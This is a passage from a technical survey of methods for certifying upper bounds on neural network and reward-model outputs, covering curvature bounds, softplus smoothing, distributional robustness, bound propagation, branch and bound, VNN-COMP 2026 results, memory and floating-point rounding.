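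### Turning the bound into a search

The closed formula assumes that the steepest direction at the centre is also the direction of greatest curvature, all the way out. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, found a tighter bound by searching. They worked with classifiers. For a reward, the argument starts from a penalised version of the problem:

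d(η) = max over all x of [ r(x) − (η/2)·(‖x − x0‖² − ρ²) ].

Inside the ball of radius ρ, the penalty term is never negative. So for every η ≥ 0, d(η) is at least the true maximum over the ball, and would be a valid certificate if we could compute it. The curvature bound lets us do this when η ≥ M, because the penalty lowers every eigenvalue of the Hessian by η, which makes the penalised function concave. Every local maximum is then a global maximum, so gradient ascent finds it. We then pick the η ≥ M that gives the smallest d(η).

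The certificate is exact if the peak lies at distance ρ from x0. The penalty there is zero, so d(η) equals the score of an input in the ball, and the attack and the certificate give the same value.

The function sin x around x0 = 0 shows both cases, with M = 1. For ρ = 0.5, setting η = 1.76 puts the peak at 0.5, and the bound is sin 0.5 = 0.48, which is exact. For ρ = 1, an exact bound would need η = 0.54, but the curvature bound doesn't guarantee concavity at that value. The best permitted choice is η = 1, which gives a bound of 0.90. For comparison, the true maximum is 0.84, the Lipschitz bound is 1 and the closed formula gives 1.5.

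A similar dual problem finds the smallest change to an input that flips a comparison. Singla and Feizi tried both on MNIST classifiers with layers of 1,024 sigmoid units. With ordinary training, the search for the worst input within radius 0.5 was provably exact on 5% of images for two-layer networks and on none for four-layer networks. After training with a penalty on M, it was exact on every image at both depths, but accuracy fell from 98.8% to 98.3% with two layers and from 98.2% to 95.2% with four. The search for the nearest flipping input was exact less often, on 44% of images with two layers and 20% with four.

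### Bounding the curvature of a deep network

All of this needs a proven M. For one hidden layer, r(x) = Σ w_i·σ(a_i·x + b_i), and the Hessian is

Σ w_i·σ″(z_i)·a_i·a_iᵀ, where z_i is the input to unit i.

Only σ″ depends on the network's input, and its range is known in advance (−0.77 to 0.77 for tanh). Setting every σ″ to its worst value turns the sum into a fixed matrix, whose largest eigenvalue is a valid M.

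For deeper networks, Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, carry the bound from layer to layer. The slope of a composition f(g(x)) is the slope of f times the slope of g, and either factor can change as x moves. This gives

M of the composition ≤ L_f·M_g + M_f·L_g².

Suppose every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and a curvature of 1. The Lipschitz bound doubles with each layer, while the curvature bound rises through 1, 6, 28 and 120 over the first four. After ten layers, the bounds are 1,024 and 523,776, and even where the gradient is zero, the second-order certificate is tighter than the Lipschitz one only within a radius of 0.004. If every layer instead has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the curvature bound grows by only 1 per layer, to 10 after ten. Entesari and colleagues recommend such layers for this reason.

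They also tighten the constants in two ways. First, they split each activation into a straight line plus a remainder with a smaller slope, so that the linear parts of successive layers can cancel before they take norms. Second, they compare other inputs only with x0, not with each other, which is enough for a certificate around x0. For tanh at x = 2, the resulting *anchored* constant is below 0.582, compared with a global constant of 1.

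Convolutional layers need an extra step because the spectral norm of a convolution is slow to compute exactly. In *Fantastic Four*, Singla and Feizi (2019) derived four upper bounds that are quick to compute and took the smallest. On the layers of a standard image network (ResNet-18), this bound was between 1.02 and 1.8 times the exact norm and usually took about 0.03 seconds per layer to compute. They showed robustness certificates only for a network with a single convolutional layer.

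### Training for low curvature

Without help from training, these bounds deteriorate quickly with depth. Adding a small multiple of the bound on M to the training loss, which is called *curvature regularisation*, largely prevents this. Singla and Feizi report these mean certified radii for sigmoid networks on MNIST:

| Layers | Radius, ordinary training | Radius, with penalty | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with penalty |
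|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.485 | 0.847 | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 0.069 | 1.078 | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| 4 | 0.0045 | 1.053 | 98.4% | 97.4% |

Singla and Feizi compared these radii with those of a competing method that carries linear bounds through the layers. On the ordinary two-layer network, the curvature certificate already gave a larger mean radius than the competing method's 0.28. On the ordinary three- and four-layer networks, the competing method did much better, with mean radii of 0.25 and 0.20, and the curvature certificate gave larger radii only after training with the penalty. With softplus units and adversarial training added, Singla and Feizi certified 70%, 58% and 53% of images at radius 1.58 for two, three and four layers, while the best competing training methods reached about 45%. Their certificates cover only 150 randomly chosen images per network.

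Penalising *measured* curvature is a weaker step. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, prove a robustness bound that uses the largest curvature anywhere in a ball, but they train on the curvature at the data point alone, assuming the two are about equal. Their evidence therefore comes from attacks. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, their networks resisted attacks better than networks with only a gradient penalty, though adversarial training did better than both up to a perturbation size of 4.

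By 2024, Entesari and colleagues could apply curvature penalties to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The table compares their results with those of methods based on Lipschitz constants.

| Network | Method | Accuracy | Certified at radius 0.14 | Certified at radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 fully connected layers, 4M parameters | Lipschitz | 60.6% | 42.7% | 12.6% |
| | Curvature | 62.1% | 52.1% | 29.2% |
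| Convolutional, 0.7M parameters | Lipschitz | 58.6% | 36.3% | 7.4% |
| | Curvature | 61.2% | 49.5% | 17.0% |
| Convolutional with 1-Lipschitz layers, 1M parameters | Lipschitz | 57.2% | 45.0% | 26.5% |
| | Lipschitz and curvature | 53.2% | 46.6% | 31.6% |

For one six-layer network, they also proved from curvature alone that a successful attack exists on 645 of the 10,000 test images. This puts the share of images the network handles robustly at radius 0.14 between 47.2% and 49.7%, and an ordinary attack lowers the upper bound to 48.5%. Such a narrow gap is rare, but a radius of 0.14 is tiny compared with the 27.7 units between mid-grey and the farthest possible image of this size, and an optimiser working on a learned objective can move that far.

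### Later work on smooth networks

Sharifi and Fazlyab's *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) covers larger regions by splitting them into boxes, bounding each box with the better of the Lipschitz and second-order certificates, and splitting further until the bounds are tight enough. The curvature bound works well on small boxes because its error shrinks with the square of the box's size.

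Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, go one order further. They use the actual Hessian at the centre, with largest eigenvalue λ, and a limit K on how fast the Hessian can change:

rise ≤ ‖g‖·ρ + max(λ, 0)·ρ²/2 + K·ρ³/6.

In our running example with ρ = 0.1, taking λ = 5 and K = 60 lowers the bound from 0.2 to 0.135. The method was tested on a small network that steers a simulated quadrotor and has 6 inputs and two hidden layers of 32 tanh units. At a tolerance of 0.01, the number of boxes fell from 908,000 to 120,000 and the running time from 320 seconds to 109. At a tolerance of 0.001, the number of boxes fell by almost three quarters, but the running time only fell from 555 seconds to 531 because each box takes more computation.

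That is still a very small network by 2026 standards. In the version for boxes, the λ term is also multiplied by the number of inputs, which is harmless with 6 inputs but becomes a problem with 784.

### Kinks

Everything above assumes that the gradient changes at a limited rate. A ReLU's gradient jumps from 0 to 1 at the kink, so no finite M is valid.

The formula still gives a bound when the function is not smooth, but the bound can be false. Anyone who measures the second derivative of max(0, x) at sample points will find zero every time and conclude that M = 0. The function and its slope are both zero at x = −1, so the formula gives an upper bound of 0, although the function reaches 1 at x = 1. In the two-unit example, the score, the gradient and the Hessian are all zero at (−0.5, 0), so the formula again gives an upper bound of 0, but the maximum is 2. Standard software computes a Hessian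 of zero for a ReLU network without warning.

The curvature bound M = 0 is correct only in a region where no unit switches. In any other region, the function has curvature, all of it at the kinks.

A curvature bound does not require a second derivative at every point. The exponential linear unit (ELU) equals z for positive z and e^z − 1 for negative z. Its second derivative jumps from 1 to 0 at zero, but its slope is continuous and changes at a rate of at most 1. Entesari and colleagues point out that their method bounds changes in the gradient without using the Hessian, so it covers the ELU.

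Many transformers use smooth activations such as GELU and have no kinks, but they still have no global M. In the three-token attention example, the slope at t = 0 was (1 + 2s²)/3. Its derivative with respect to s is 4s/3, which grows without limit as s grows.

### Replacing ReLU with softplus

One repair is to bound a smooth function that lies above the network. The softplus function with sharpness β is

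s_β(z) = ln(1 + e^(βz)) / β.

The softplus function, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, is a smooth approximation to the ReLU, max(0, z). It is always above the ReLU, by at most ln 2/β, and the gap is widest at z = 0. Its second derivative is at most β/4. A larger β therefore brings softplus closer to the ReLU but increases its maximum curvature.

In the two-unit example, replace both ReLUs and start from the centre of the square:

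- The smoothed score at the centre is 2·ln 2/β, although the true score is 0.
- Each unit has slope ½ there, so the gradient is (1, 0), which adds at most 1 over the square.
- The Hessian's largest eigenvalue is at most β/2, and the squared distance to a corner is 2, so curvature adds at most β/2.

The smoothed function is nowhere below the original, so

max of r ≤ 2·ln 2/β + 1 + β/2.

| Sharpness β | Smoothing error | Slope | Curvature | Bound |
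|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.77 | 1 | 0.25 | 4.02 |
| 1.67 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 1 | 5 | 6.14 |

The best choice is β = 2·√(ln 2) ≈ 1.67, where the smoothing error equals the curvature term. The resulting certificate of 2.67 is tighter than the Euclidean Lipschitz certificate of 2.83 but looser than the exact value of 2.

The repair makes the certificate valid, but near a kink it removes the advantage that second-order bounds have at small radii. If we shrink the square to a half-width of h and choose β again, the best sharpness becomes 1.67/h and the bound becomes 2.67·h. The bound therefore shrinks in proportion to the square's size, as a Lipschitz bound does.

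A quadratic can also be a better smooth upper bound than softplus. Singla and Feizi handled two-layer ReLU networks by finding a quadratic function that bounds the network's output. In our example, the parabola (z + √2)²/(4√2) is at least max(0, z) everywhere, with equality at z = ±√2. Replacing both units with it gives a bound of 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41.

If a unit has a negative output weight, overestimating its activation lowers the score, so the proof has to use a smooth function that lies below the ReLU, such as softplus shifted down by ln 2/β. In deep networks, later layers can also magnify smoothing errors from earlier ones.

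The best softplus sharpness β for a proof may differ greatly from the best one for training. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that adversarially trained networks resisted attacks best when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, which for softplus means a β of 16 to 40. The two goals need not conflict if the deployed network uses ReLUs, because the softplus is then used only in the proof.

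Another way to handle a non-smooth ReLU network is to bound the curvature of a fixed loss applied to its outputs, since the loss formula is smooth. The Bradley–Terry loss has a second derivative of at most 1/4 in the score gap, and *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) derives a curvature limit of 1/2 for cross-entropy in the classifier's outputs. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* gives the corresponding limit in the features that feed the last layer as D²/4, where D is the largest distance between two rows of that layer's weight matrix. This limit certifies the loss against changes to the features. Certifying it against changes to the input also requires a Lipschitz bound for the layers that compute the features, and the looseness of that bound makes the certificate looser too.

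### Worst-case average loss when the data shift

The certificates so far concern single inputs. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, bound an average instead: the highest expected loss under any distribution close to the one that produced the data. They measure closeness by the *Wasserstein distance*, the lowest average cost of moving one distribution's points onto the other's. Let moving a point from z0 to z cost half the squared distance between them, and let b be the permitted average cost. Then for any price γ ≥ 0,

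worst average loss ≤ γ·b + average over the data of φ_γ(z0),

φ_γ(z0) = max over z of [ ℓ(z) − (γ/2)·‖z − z0‖² ].

To see why, subtract a penalty of γ from the loss for each unit the adversary moves a data point. The penalized loss at any data point is at most φ_γ, and the average penalty is at most γ·b, so the average loss is at most γ·b plus the average of φ_γ. The worst-case average loss equals this bound when γ is chosen to minimize it.

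For the loss ℓ(z) = z²/2 and data whose squares average 1, the ordinary average loss is 0.5. Setting b = 0.02 allows every point to move by 0.2. The penalty γ = 6 gives the smallest bound, 0.12 + 0.60 = 0.72, and an adversary reaches it exactly by multiplying every point by 1.2. The same budget would also let one point in a hundred move by 2, so the certificate gives little information about the worst individual input.

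The maximisation inside φ_γ is Singla and Feizi's penalised search with a single penalty weight, γ, for the whole data set. It is easy to solve when γ is at least M, which is why the method needs a smooth loss. This condition on γ also limits the method to small shifts, because large ones call for a γ below M. On MNIST, with a convolutional ELU network, Sinha and colleagues report that the penalised problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training data. When they trained against a larger shift, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of the data, and they describe the method in that regime as a heuristic like any other.

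A guarantee about the true data distribution, rather than the sample, needs an extra error term that shrinks with the square root of the sample size but grows with the complexity of the network. Sinha and colleagues left this term out of their plots and say it may be too large for security-critical use. The certificate holds without it for a fixed set of test examples.

With ReLUs the inequality still holds, but φ_γ becomes hard to compute. Suppose the loss is max(0, z), with a data point at z0 = −0.1 and γ = 1. Gradient ascent starts where the slope is zero, stays there and returns 0. The true maximum is 0.4, at z = 0.9, so the computed value is too low to be a valid certificate. Raising γ doesn't help, because for any γ a data point at −1/(4γ) causes the same failure. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding worst-case perturbations of ReLU networks is NP-hard in general. In a small two-dimensional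 experiment, their training gave a symmetric decision boundary with ELUs and a lopsided one with ReLUs.

*Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) applies the same kind of certificate to classifiers averaged over Gaussian noise. Averaging removes the kinks. With noise of standard deviation s, the second derivative of a single averaged ReLU is at most 0.4/s. The certificate holds for the averaged network, but the original may still have higher peaks.

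## Verification by bound propagation and branch and bound

Curvature bounds fail at the kinks in a ReLU network, but the network is linear between them, and linear functions are easy to maximise. Verification methods use this by propagating bounds through the network layer by layer. Where the resulting bound is too loose, they split the problem into cases according to which units are active.

### From a yes-or-no question to a maximum

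In each query, a verifier checks whether r(x) is at most u for every x in the region. It settles this by finding a counterexample, an input in the region with r(x) > u, or by proving that none exists. Such a proof certifies u as an upper bound on r over the region.

*Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes how to find a maximum with such a tool. The simplest way is bisection. In the two-unit example, a quick attack gives a lower bound of 1.8 on the worst case, and a quick certificate gives an upper bound of 4. The first query checks whether r can exceed the midpoint, 2.9. It can't, so the upper bound drops to 2.9, and the next two queries lower it to 2.35 and then 2.075. The fourth query, at 1.94, returns a counterexample, which raises the lower bound instead. Each query at least halves the gap, so ten queries shrink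 it from 2.2 to about 0.002. Bisection needs a complete verifier, because an answer of "unknown" moves neither bound.

Successive bisection queries repeat much of the same work, so Strong and colleagues built the maximisation into the search. The search keeps the best score found so far and discards any part of the problem whose upper bound is no higher. This ran faster than bisection.

They also consider methods that compute the exact set of possible outputs as a union of convex pieces. Maximising over one piece is a *linear programme*, a linear objective under linear constraints, which solvers handle quickly. Finding the maximum can take fewer linear programmes than checking a property, because checking a property may need several per piece. However, the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

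### Interval bounds

Computing a guaranteed range for every unit gives an upper bound with the least computation. The top of a weighted sum's range uses the top of each input's range where the weight is positive and the bottom where it is negative. A ReLU then raises any negative end of the range to 0. In the two-unit example, both units' inputs range from −2 to 2, which gives the earlier bound of 4.

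Interval bounds don't record that both units depend on the same x2. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates this with the same two sums and no ReLUs. Adding x1 + x2 to x1 − x2 gives 2·x1, which lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic returns −4 to 4.

The error compounds with depth. If every layer outputs the sum and the difference of its two inputs, two layers double each input but quadruple the interval widths. After 20 layers, the true ranges have grown by a factor of 1,024 and the intervals by a factor of about a million.

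### Linear relaxations

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of the shared inputs by replacing each ReLU with two straight lines. If a unit's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

λ·z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l) for any λ between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. CROWN starts at the output and works backwards, substituting a line for each unit. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line where the unit's weight is positive and the lower line where it is negative. This leaves a linear function of the original inputs. Its maximum over a box is easy to find by setting each input with a positive coefficient to its upper limit and each input with a negative coefficient to its lower limit.

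In the two-unit example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1 and

r ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2.

The x2 terms cancel, which interval arithmetic could not achieve, and the bound falls from 4 to 3.

The slope λ of the lower line can be any value between 0 and 1, and α-CROWN chooses it separately for each unit by gradient descent on the final bound. The two-unit example never uses a lower line because both output weights are positive. An example that does is x − max(0, x), which never exceeds 0 for x between −1 and 1. The relaxation gives (1 − λ)·x, which is at most 1 − λ, so the bound is 1 for λ = 0, 0.5 for λ = ½ and 0 for λ = 1. The optimiser can stop at any time, since every λ between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

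### The convex barrier

In the two-unit example, even the tightest convex relaxation of each unit gives a bound of 3. For a unit with input z between −2 and 2 and output h = max(0, z), the tightest convex set containing every pair (z, h) is the triangle with corners (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). If we require only that each unit's pair lies in its triangle, maximising h₁ + h₂ is a linear programme whose maximum is still 3. At the input (1, 0), for instance, both units receive 1 and should output 1, but the triangles allow each to output 1.5.

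Researchers call this limit the *convex barrier*. No convex relaxation that treats each unit separately and uses only the range of its input can give a tighter bound than the triangles. More computing time doesn't help either, because 3 is the exact solution of the relaxed problem.

Getting past the barrier requires a constraint that involves several units together. In this case, one is

h₁ + h₂ ≤ x1 + 1.

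The two sides are equal at all four corners of the square. The left side is convex and the right side is linear, so the inequality holds throughout the square. Adding it to the linear programme lowers the bound to 2, the true maximum. A constraint like this, which removes only combinations that the network can't produce, is called a *cutting plane*.

Large networks have a huge number of possible cuts, most of which barely help. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines α-CROWN with the case-by-case search described below. Its cutting-plane extension, BICCOS, derives useful cuts from combinations of on and off states that the search has ruled out.

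### Branch and bound

The other way past the barrier is to split a unit into its two states, on and off. The unit is linear in each state, so it no longer needs a relaxation. The search bounds each case and splits a case again only if its bound is still higher than the best score found.

| Case | Upper bound | What the search does |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 3 | Splits the first unit |
| First unit off | 2 | Finds that r(1, −1) = 2 and stops here |
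| First unit on | 3 | Splits the second unit |
| Both units on | 2 | Stops, since 2 is already attained |
| First on, second off | 2 | Stops, since 2 is already attained |

Checking all four cases, as before, gives the same exact answer, but the search needed only three because the relaxation was already tight when the first unit was off. Verifying larger networks depends on reducing the number of cases in this way.

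Reluplex, a 2017 verifier, solves a linear programme for every case, which uses all the constraints but is slow. β-CROWN avoids these linear programmes by including the split in the bound propagation. On a branch where a unit is on, its input z is at least 0, so adding β·z to the upper bound for any β ≥ 0 keeps the bound valid on that branch. Where a unit is off, we subtract β·z instead. For example, when the unit in x − max(0, x) is off, the function is x. Its maximum over the whole interval from −1 to 1 is 1, but this branch contains only x ≤ 0. Subtracting β·x with β = 1 gives 0, the correct maximum for the branch.

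Gradient descent optimizes the α and β values together. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that the remaining work is matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can bound thousands of cases at once.

### Mixed-integer encodings and NP-completeness

One can also give the entire problem to a general-purpose solver. A *mixed-integer programme* is a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a unit whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, add a variable a that must equal 0 or 1, and require

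h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and a = 0 forces h = 0, so the encoding is exact. If we let a take any value from 0 to 1, the constraints reduce to the triangle, so the solver starts from the same bound of 3 and then branches on a. A unit whose range excludes zero needs no such variable, so solvers first tighten the ranges.

All these exact methods can take exponential time. The paper that introduced Reluplex proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, using a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part clauses can be true. The connection is easy to build for a scalar reward:

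- Make each variable of the formula an input between 0 and 1.
- For a clause such as "A or B or not C", subtract max(0, C − A − B). With inputs of 0 and 1, this costs 1 point if the clause fails and nothing if it holds.
- For each variable x, subtract x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is positive unless x is exactly 0 or 1.

The resulting reward never exceeds 0, and it reaches 0 only at an assignment that makes the formula true. A fast algorithm for maximising any one-layer ReLU reward would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and no known algorithm does that for every formula.

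### Closing the gap from both sides

A certified bound alone doesn't show how far it is from the true worst case. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) combines β-CROWN certificates with a stronger attack and splits units until the certified bound and the attack's bound nearly meet.

The attack represents a unit's input as z = p − q, where p and q are at least 0 and their product is 0. Then p equals max(0, z) exactly, with no on/off variable. A nonlinear solver adjusts the network's input together with all the p and q values. It may stop at a local optimum, but any solution it finds corresponds to a real input, so it is a valid attack. The search also uses the solution to guess which units are on near the worst case and choose what to split next.

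On ten MNIST images, Li and colleagues measured how far each bound was from the exact optimum:

| Largest change to a pixel | CROWN certificate | α-CROWN certificate | E-Globe attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 | 42.7 | 35.5 | 0.43 |

Allowing changes ten times as large made the α-CROWN error 76 times as large. This is a problem for learned objectives, whose regions usually have to be far larger than these. At the larger size, the attack took 1.4 seconds on average, while an exact mixed-integer solver took 161 seconds.

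The solver's running time depended mainly on how many units could switch within the region. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, once that number passed about 120, the solver was typically a hundred times slower than the attack, and many runs hit the limit of 2,500 seconds. Li and colleagues also report that their attack always came close to the optimum, while standard projected gradient descent did so on 42% of images at one perturbation size and 21% at another. The score of any input gradient descent tries is a valid bound, even when it finds no counterexample. Li and colleagues say it gives no valid bound in that case, so their comparison may be unfair to it.

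Li and colleagues classify E-Globe as formally incomplete because it can stop with a gap remaining. In a hard case they examined closely, the attack had nearly found the worst input within the first few rounds of splitting. Almost all later progress came from the certificate, so most of the effort went into proving that no input was worse.

### The 2026 verification competition

The best evidence on how far these methods scale comes from an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the results of 13 tools, which the organisers ran on cloud machines of equal cost. Each problem, or *instance*, consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits within one benchmark may total about six hours.

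A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for an unsolved instance, and it loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. The regular track contained the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, with 3,373 instances in total. The highest possible score was therefore 2,400.

| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Penalised answers |
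|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 (94%) | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 (92%) | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 (79%) | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 (78%) | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 (59%) | 0 |

Vibecheck's two developers produced it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code. It mixes most of the techniques described above.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows how much branching contributes. It runs a gradient attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never branches. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far short of the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. Part of that difference comes from the choice of problems, because several benchmarks exclude instances that CROWN alone could settle.

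α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. One of them consists of 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and three other tools also solved all of it. NP-completeness rules out a method that is fast on every network (unless 3-SAT turns out to be easy), but many particular networks are manageable.

Its results on a selection of benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Refuted | Solved |
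|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| Image classification (VGG16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Image generator and critic (cGAN) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 95% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
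| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 62% |

These percentages cover only the chosen instances, so they don't measure the share of all inputs that a tool could handle. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six networks trained to be easy to verify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It failed to settle 5% of them. He then selected 60 questions, mostly slow or unsolved, for another competition benchmark, and the tool solved 63% of those.

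Claimed proofs also get less scrutiny than claimed violations. Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but the tools aren't required to output a proof that others can check. The organisers treat a claimed proof as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. They name checkable proofs as a long-term goal.

### A large image network and two tiny transformers

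α,β-CROWN settled all of the VGG16 instances but only 62% of the vision transformer instances, even though VGG16 has around 2,000 times as many parameters. Some of this difference is due to how the benchmarks were set up. The VGG16 benchmark has 18 instances and allows an average of 20 minutes for each. The transformer benchmark has 200 instances and allows 100 seconds for each, and its designers had removed the easy proofs and the images for which a strong attack found a counterexample.

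The networks also differ. VGG16 is built from convolutions, ReLUs and maximum operations, which are all piecewise linear. The properties to be verified allow small changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image. If few pixels change, or all of them change very little, most units stay on or stay off and need no relaxation. Verification then requires a large calculation but only a modest number of cases.

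The transformers have only two or three layers with three attention heads each, and the property lets each colour value change by at most 1/255, a single step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. But attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and such products are hard to relax tightly. If a and b both lie between −1 and 1, the tightest concave upper bound on a·b equals 1 at a = b = 0, where the true product is 0. Splitting also helps less than it does for a ReLU, which becomes exactly linear after one split. A product gets closer to linear as its ranges shrink, but no finite number of splits makes it exactly linear.

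These models are also easier to verify than ordinary transformers. Their designers made them shallow and narrow, and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear rescaling at test time. The models classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, but the benchmark can't confirm that result. Its designers removed nearly all the instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks, so α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs are the more reliable figure.

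### What this implies for reward models

The VGG16 result shows that a large parameter count does not by itself prevent verification. But a language reward model also has attention in every layer, and its inputs vary far more. Replacing a single word typically moves its token vector much further than a one-step colour change (1/255) moves a pixel, and a policy may replace all the words. The Skywork model, with 8 billion parameters, is also 58 times the size of VGG16 and more than 100,000 times the size of the transformers on which the best tools fail in a third of instances.

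Checking texts one by one is infeasible. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier which can only query the model must, in the worst case, try every string in the domain. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^250 responses of 50 tokens. The paper concludes that practical verification needs a domain with a compact description, such as all strings that match a given pattern, and a method that analyses the description as a whole.

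*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that leading verifiers usually give up completeness in order to scale to large networks. Even partial results on language models cover only parts of the network. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies the behaviour of individual attention layers in GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. CROWN had beaten plain interval bounds on smaller models but did worse than them on GPT-2. The paper's own method represents sets of inputs by polynomials and takes about a second per sample. Its bounds apply to single attention layers, which falls far short of bounding a score that depends on all of them.

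Two of the competition's benchmarks suggest more modest targets. In the sentence-classification benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a vector, the benchmark reduces the vector to 30 numbers, and a separate network with 128 hidden units classifies the result. For each sentence, the designers generated paraphrases and misspellings and took the smallest box that contained all their vectors. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 boxes, proving the property for 418 and finding counterexamples in 662.

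A proof of this kind does not cover the language model that produces the vectors. It does not apply to a paraphrase whose vector falls outside the box, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence. In many reward models, the part after the language model is a single linear layer, which is trivial to bound over a box, but proving which vectors the language model can produce is hard.

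The image-generator benchmark joins a generator to a learned critic so that the pair can be verified as one network. The generator turns a distance and four noise values into a picture of a vehicle, and the critic estimates the distance from the picture. The property therefore covers only pictures that the generator can make, which vary in five dimensions instead of thousands. Each instance still restricts the five inputs to small ranges, and the property was false in 12 of the 20 instances that α,β-CROWN settled. The same approach would suit a learned objective whose optimiser is a known, fixed generator with few inputs. A language policy that is still being trained fits this description poorly because its weights keep changing.

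### Memory

Even when a proof is mathematically possible, computing it may take more memory than the hardware has. A verifier has to store the network's weights and a linear bound for each unit. Consider a transformer layer with 10,000 units per token and 1,000 tokens, whose input has 4 million coordinates. Storing a linear bound for all 10 million unit inputs would take 40 trillion coefficients, or 160 terabytes at 32 bits each. Verifiers can process the units in batches instead, but this takes longer.

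Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from the training of large models to spread this load over several graphics processors. *Tensor parallelism* divides both the weights and the bound coefficients. With two processors, it cut peak memory per processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes on a network with one very wide hidden layer. But to limit communication between processors, their version uses interval bounds inside the divided parts of deeper networks. The resulting bounds remain valid but loosen rapidly with depth. On MNIST networks of width 256, they matched the single-processor bounds at the shallowest depth, but differed by about 5 at the next depth and by almost 800 at the deepest.

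*Fully sharded* storage divides only the weights among the processors, which assemble each layer's weights when they need them and discard them afterwards. The arithmetic doesn't change, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. Peak memory fell by 34–39% on wide networks. The technique also worked with branch and bound, completing a proof for the larger CIFAR-100 network from the competition.

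With branch and bound, though, most of the memory held α slopes rather than weights. A verifier may keep different slopes for every unit, every bound it computes and every case in a batch. Dividing the weights among more processors doesn't reduce the memory needed for the slopes, so this technique alone won't scale verification to a reward model.

### Rounding errors

All the proofs above treat the network as a function of real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. Consider

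r(x) = max(0, x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 for x between 0 and 1.5.

A bound proved in real arithmetic can fail for the program that computes the reward in floating point. Suppose r(x) = (x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216, where x is at most 1.5. In real arithmetic r(x) = x, so 1.5 is an exact upper bound. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the numbers just above 16,777,216 are 2 apart, so at x = 1.5 the sum rounds up to 16,777,218 and the program returns 2. The program would return 1.5 if it cancelled the two large numbers before adding x, so whether a bound holds can depend on the order of operations.

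Trained networks seldom contain such extreme numbers, but they perform billions of operations, and different hardware or software may perform them in a different order. Many large models also run at 16 bits. In the common bfloat16 format, scores between 32 and 64 are rounded to the nearest 0.25, so 43.78 becomes 43.75.

The verifier's arithmetic is another source of error. If the verifier rounds an upper bound down, the bound it certifies may be lower than the true maximum. The standard remedy is to round every upper bound up and every lower bound down. PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic on a CPU, but they don't make this claim for GPUs, which the largest problems need.

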